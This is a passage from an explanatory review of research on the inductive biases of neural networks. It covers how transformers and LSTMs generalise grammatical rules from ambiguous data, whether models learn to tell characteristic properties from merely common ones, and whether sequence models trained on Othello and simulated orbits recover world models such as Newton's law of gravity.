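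One type of network scored anywhere from 17% to 90% in runs that differed only in the initial weights and the order of the examples, so architecture and the content of the data can't explain the spread.

Only networks that were given the correct grammatical tree for each sentence, and had an architecture built around it, chose the hierarchical rule in both this task and a second one on verb tenses. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers strongly prefer linear rules. It attributed their success with real grammar mainly to their enormous training sets.

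### Predicting the whole sentence

That conclusion depended on how the researchers trained the transformers. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noticed that the earlier studies had counted only errors in the question during training, whereas a language model learns to predict every token, including those in the statement. They trained transformers from scratch with five different objectives on the same ambiguous data. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on familiar sentence types. On the new kind of question, the models trained by next-token prediction chose the main auxiliary about 75% of the time on average. Next-token prediction was the only objective that consistently led to the hierarchical rule across all the tasks.

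A GRU also switched to the hierarchical rule when trained this way, so the preference is not unique to transformers. This preference took time to develop, and the models mastered the familiar sentences well before they generalised to the new ones. Some runs ended with perfect scores and others did much worse, so the optimiser's path still affected the outcome.

One likely reason the objective matters is that it makes the model learn from evidence that the other objectives leave unused. In "The cat that does chase the dogs does sleep", the second "does" agrees with "cat", although "dogs" is nearer. Identifying the subject helps a model predict this word, but a model can copy the sentence without doing so. The pairs of statements and questions fit both rules, but the statements alone contain evidence of hierarchical structure.

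Ahuja and colleagues express a similar idea in terms of simplicity. For a related task on verb agreement, they scored grammars on a combination of simplicity and fit to the data. Transformers generalised hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar scored better, but not in a case where a linear grammar scored better. This can't be the whole explanation, because on two of the tasks, models whose loss left out the input sentence did as well as ordinary language models in some settings.

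### Two rules in one network

To study the models before they generalised, Ahuja and colleagues removed some of the attention heads from partly trained models without changing any other weights. After 15,000 steps, one model formed 30% of the new questions correctly. Removing one set of heads raised this to 100%, and removing a different set lowered it to 0% while the model still formed all the familiar kinds of question correctly, so the same network contained both rules.

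The linear rule became detectable after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical rule after about 9,000. At that point, the complete model still got only 5% of the new questions right. The model could apply the hierarchical rule long before it generally did so. A probe that found information about sentence structure at this stage would have poorly predicted the model's behaviour.

The search for a selection of heads that followed the hierarchical rule used 100 questions of the new kind, so it might have assembled a rule that the model had not learned. Two controls make this unlikely. The same search found neither rule in untrained networks. When the researchers added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a selection that followed the linear rule with any of 128 search settings. Adding examples that fitted only the linear rule made the hierarchical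 selection disappear. The ambiguity of the training data seems to have kept both rules in the network.

### Preferences left by earlier text

Ahuja and colleagues deliberately avoided models already trained on ordinary language. Several studies, reviewed in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), had found that such training can give a model an acquired bias toward hierarchical rules.

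Training on text also helps models learn tasks that have little to do with language. In *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, Madasu and Srivastava (2022) compared trained and untrained copies of models such as BERT on 19 tasks, including finding the median of a list and recognising palindromes. Even with 10,000 examples, the untrained models didn't learn to recognise palindromes and anagrams, while the trained ones did much better. Smaller untrained models narrowed the gap on average but didn't close it, so having too many parameters for so few examples doesn't fully explain why the untrained models did worse.

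Madasu and Srivastava then trained models on text with the words of each sentence in random order. Compared with training on normal text, average accuracy across six tasks fell by only about two percentage points for BERT and rose by about two for another model, so grammar can't account for most of the benefit. However, their tasks came with enough examples to identify the right rule. The results show that earlier training on text makes some rules easier to learn, but not which of two rules a model would learn if both fit the examples equally well.

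### Grammar without direct evidence

The artificial corpora in these experiments contained little except statements and questions, and the models went through them many times. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained models on more natural text, consisting of transcribed speech, stories and simple articles. They used 10 to 50 million words, roughly what children encounter by age five, and removed the sentences that directly supported the correct rule for questions and for three other constructions. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences, checking whether the models gave the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability.

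Transformers did better than chance on all four constructions but were weakest on questions at the larger scales, as these scores for correct choices on questions show:

| Model | 10 million words | 30 million words | 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% |
| LSTM | 53.4% | 50.6% | 45.8% |
| Model using only the last four words | 60.7% | 56.8% | 56.9% |

The model in the last row uses only four words of context, so it can't follow a rule about main verbs that holds for sentences of any length, yet it did better than the transformer in the first row. The transformer's small advantage over chance may therefore come from familiar word combinations rather than from the hierarchical rule. Restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for questions, did not consistently help. More text did help, since GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes,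 scored 78.7%.

Yang and colleagues also tried to give a small transformer better biases by training it first on sequences of matching brackets, guiding its attention with grammatical trees, or making it concentrate on recent words early in training and gradually relaxing this limit. These changes improved its grammar in general, but each helped with different constructions and none closed the gap with children. So a bias towards hierarchy doesn't guarantee that a model will favour the right rule for a particular construction.

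Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, had more success with word order. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" but not "fluffy two dogs". People who learn an artificial language with only one modifier per noun tend to choose the corresponding order when they first combine modifiers. They put the modifier most closely tied to the noun's meaning nearest the noun. To recreate this situation, the researchers took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and split every noun phrase they detected that had more than one demonstrative, numeral or block of adjectives, so "two fluffy dogs" became "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs".

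Transformers trained on this text preferred the human-like order in 70% to 76% of test phrases, with no significant difference between model sizes. The preference was strongest for a demonstrative with a numeral, as in "those two dogs", where the two smaller sizes chose the human-like order 94% of the time. People in experiments usually show the strongest preference for a demonstrative with an adjective.

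Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld tested one explanation, that learners put a modifier closer to the noun if the two often occur together. Adjectives had the strongest statistical association with their nouns and demonstratives the weakest, but the strength of association didn't predict the models' preferences. Another possible source of the preferences is phrases with articles, such as "the two dogs", which the filter, as described, would leave in place. A model that had learned to treat "those" like "the" could have put "those" first for that reason. If so, much of the preference came from English text rather than from the transformer architecture. Training the same architecture on a language with the opposite order for articles would help to distinguish the effect of the text from that of the architecture.

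*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a more general way to find what causes such preferences. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. After setting aside the direct evidence, the researchers remove the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences and train a new model. They compare it with a model trained without an equal number of control sentences. If the preference weakens only when the influential sentences are removed, those sentences helped cause it, and the architecture alone was not enough to produce it.

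Linguists disagree about what these models imply for human learning. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that the biases needed for language can be flexible preferences that also help with other tasks, such as a tendency to relate pieces of information that are close together. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) argues that language models lack the biases linguists attribute to people and fail to distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones. The results on questions partly support the first view, because ordinary networks can learn a hierarchical rule from ambiguous examples. But when they learn from natural text, they need far more data than a child does, so their biases probably differ from ours.

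### Characteristic or merely common?

Data can also fit more than one rule about meaning. Most aeroplanes have wings and most carry passengers, but only wings are part of what makes something an aeroplane. Psychologists call having wings a principled property and carrying passengers a statistical one. Principled properties tend to be more common, so a learner that tracked only how common each property was would usually seem to understand the difference.

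In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) asked 84 people to rate 208 general statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the score only to 2.6. The same addition lowered "airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6. The difference between properties like having wings and properties like having passengers remained after the researchers controlled for how common each property was.

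In six older models, from BERT to GPT-2, the distinction mostly disappeared under the same control. GPT-3.5 showed a trace of it, and GPT-4 showed it clearly. Hu and colleagues take this as proof that a model can learn the distinction from language alone. But they compared vectors in the older models and asked the newer ones for ratings, so the change of method may explain part of the improvement. GPT-4 was also trained on images and given further training in answering questions.

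*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tested twelve newer models, including on a pair of statements in which the more characteristic property is the less common one. "Ducks lay eggs" describes something characteristic of ducks, although only adult females do it. "Cars have radios" is true of most cars but is only a statistical fact. All twelve models rated principled properties as more characteristic than statistical ones on average, but only seven did so when comparing properties like these two. Several also rated striking properties, such as mosquitoes carrying malaria, as characteristic, although they are not characteristic under the psychological theory. A model that has learned more than frequency may still differ from people in which properties it treats as characteristic. It may also have read about the examples in training, since linguists often use "Ducks lay eggs".

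### The inductive bias probe

For grammar, researchers can write down two rival rules in advance. It is harder to list all the alternatives to a model of the world, such as the rules of a board game or the laws of motion. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a test that needs only the candidate world model, which they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't read anything out of the activations. It measures how the model learns:

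1. Choose a world model that assigns every input sequence to a state.
2. Make up a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. Train a copy of the model on this dataset and record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with many datasets and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

The simplest world is a line of up to five positions. Each token moves the agent left or right or leaves it in place. Starting from position 1, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. Each small, made-up dataset randomly assigns every position an answer of 0 or 1. For example, one dataset might give positions 1, 2 and 5 the answer 0 and positions 3 and 4 the answer 1. A model that learns in terms of positions should give the two sequences the same answer whichever dataset it learns from, even if neither sequence appears in that dataset.

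The first score, for respecting states, measures how often the model makes the same prediction for two sequences in the same state. The second, for distinguishing states, measures how often it makes different predictions for sequences in different states. Both are needed because a model that always predicted 0 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none of them. Neither score measures accuracy, since the small dataset may not determine the correct answer for a state.

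Vafa and colleagues tested five architectures on the line and on Othello, using 100 datasets of 100 examples for each. All these models had learned from sequences of moves rather than prose, and their top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time. The table compares two of the architectures with untrained copies, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

| Model | Line of five: respects states | Line of five: distinguishes states | Othello: respects states | Othello: distinguishes states |
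|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line, learning to predict moves greatly improved the LSTM's bias. The transformer improved less and did worse than all four other architectures. All five learned from the same data with the same objective, so the architecture is a likely cause. On Othello, training didn't help the transformer respect the board and made it worse at distinguishing boards.

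Vafa and colleagues propose that the models group boards by their legal next moves, since these are what next-token prediction requires. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. When trained to output the whole board, models often predicted a wrong board that still had the right legal moves.

### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

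The planetary model that failed to learn Newton's mechanics was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each coordinate of a planet's position was a token standing for one of 7,000 intervals. The model predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed each planet would stay where it was.

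Vafa and colleagues first used a version of their probe designed for continuous quantities. Newtonian mechanics describes a planet's state by its position, its velocity and the masses involved. After training on small datasets of simple functions of this state, the model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. To see what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the search on predictions from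 a simple method that was given the true states, it found Newton's law every time.

The orbits don't reveal everything in Newton's formula. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier star, so the training data barely constrain the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the training examples. Within each system, only the distance varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was still wrong.

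The results show convincingly that the model didn't generalise according to Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also suggest that it uses a different law for each group of solar systems, but the five formulas are weaker evidence for that. If the model's predictions were merely inaccurate, a search through combinations of sines, exponentials and fractions could still return a different odd formula for each sample.

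### Absent or only unused?

A model may generalise poorly after further training because it never represented the state, or because it did but the new training failed to use it. Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello suggest the second explanation for at least part of the board. They trained models to answer three questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves answered the disc question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained copy. Its earlier training had clearly provided something useful about the discs, even though it scored no better than the untrained model on the inductive bias probe.

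The inductive bias probe measures whether a model treats the state as a single unit when it learns, which is a stricter requirement than having information about the state. The probe assigns each board a random answer, so two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to have opposite answers as two boards with nothing in common. A model that represented every square correctly might reasonably predict similar answers for similar boards, which would lower its second score. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other more than other pairs do, which could explain some of the difference Vafa and colleagues attribute to legal moves.

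The probe still helps predict how well a model will learn new tasks, even if it can't establish what the model represents. Across the models, a measure combining the two scores correlated with performance on the three questions at 0.46 to 0.97, depending on the question and how the researchers scored the answers.

A small experiment with commercial language models shows the difference between having a concept and using it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models mostly filled in the missing values badly. They had encountered Newton's law, since their training text contained plenty of physics, but they didn't recognise that it applied here. These models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better.

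### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the failure by changing how the transformer receives and uses its data. Vafa and colleagues had used 7,000 tokens for each coordinate and started each token with a random vector, so at the beginning of training the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover positions from the token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86.

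In a simpler test with sine waves, the remaining error of this map, 1 − R², was proportional to

V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of tokens and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker", because the force depends on distance. That seems too strong, given that the original model predicted positions extremely well. It must have had accurate information about them in some form, perhaps in its later layers.

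The second change was to use the coordinates directly as numbers, which makes nearby positions similar from the start. But predicting numbers lets small errors accumulate when the model continues an orbit from its own predictions. Adding random noise to the positions in the training data taught the model to tolerate such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the models that used tokens, but it still did not represent forces accurately.

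The decisive change was to the architecture. When the transformer could use 100 earlier positions, its activations contained the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit. When it could use only two, they contained the force, as linear probes showed:

| Positions the model could use | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

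Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. In these simulations both descriptions fit the data perfectly, because every planet orbited a single star of fixed mass. The model's choice between them therefore depended on its inductive bias, and the researchers could reverse that choice by changing the window length. The longer window, which led to Kepler's description, also gave more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to many positions is less sensitive to an error in any one. Training for accuracy would therefore not by itself have moved the model from Kepler's description to Newton's.

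It is less clear how much the model with the short window discovered. Suppose a planet moved 4 units to the right in the last step and will move 3 in the next. The difference of −1 is roughly proportional to the force if the steps are short, so the force can be estimated by adding and subtracting the last two positions and the next one. An accurate model with a window of two receives the first two of these positions and predicts the third, so a linear probe may be able to recover the force even if the model never calculated it separately. Restricting the model to two positions had also already given it an important part of Newton's theory, that predicting a planet's future requires no information about its past beyond its present motion.

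Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their model would apply the inverse-square law after training on a few forces. They expect a model based on forces to generalize better to unfamiliar situations. Adding a second star would test this directly, because the orbits would no longer be ellipses but the law of gravity would be the same.
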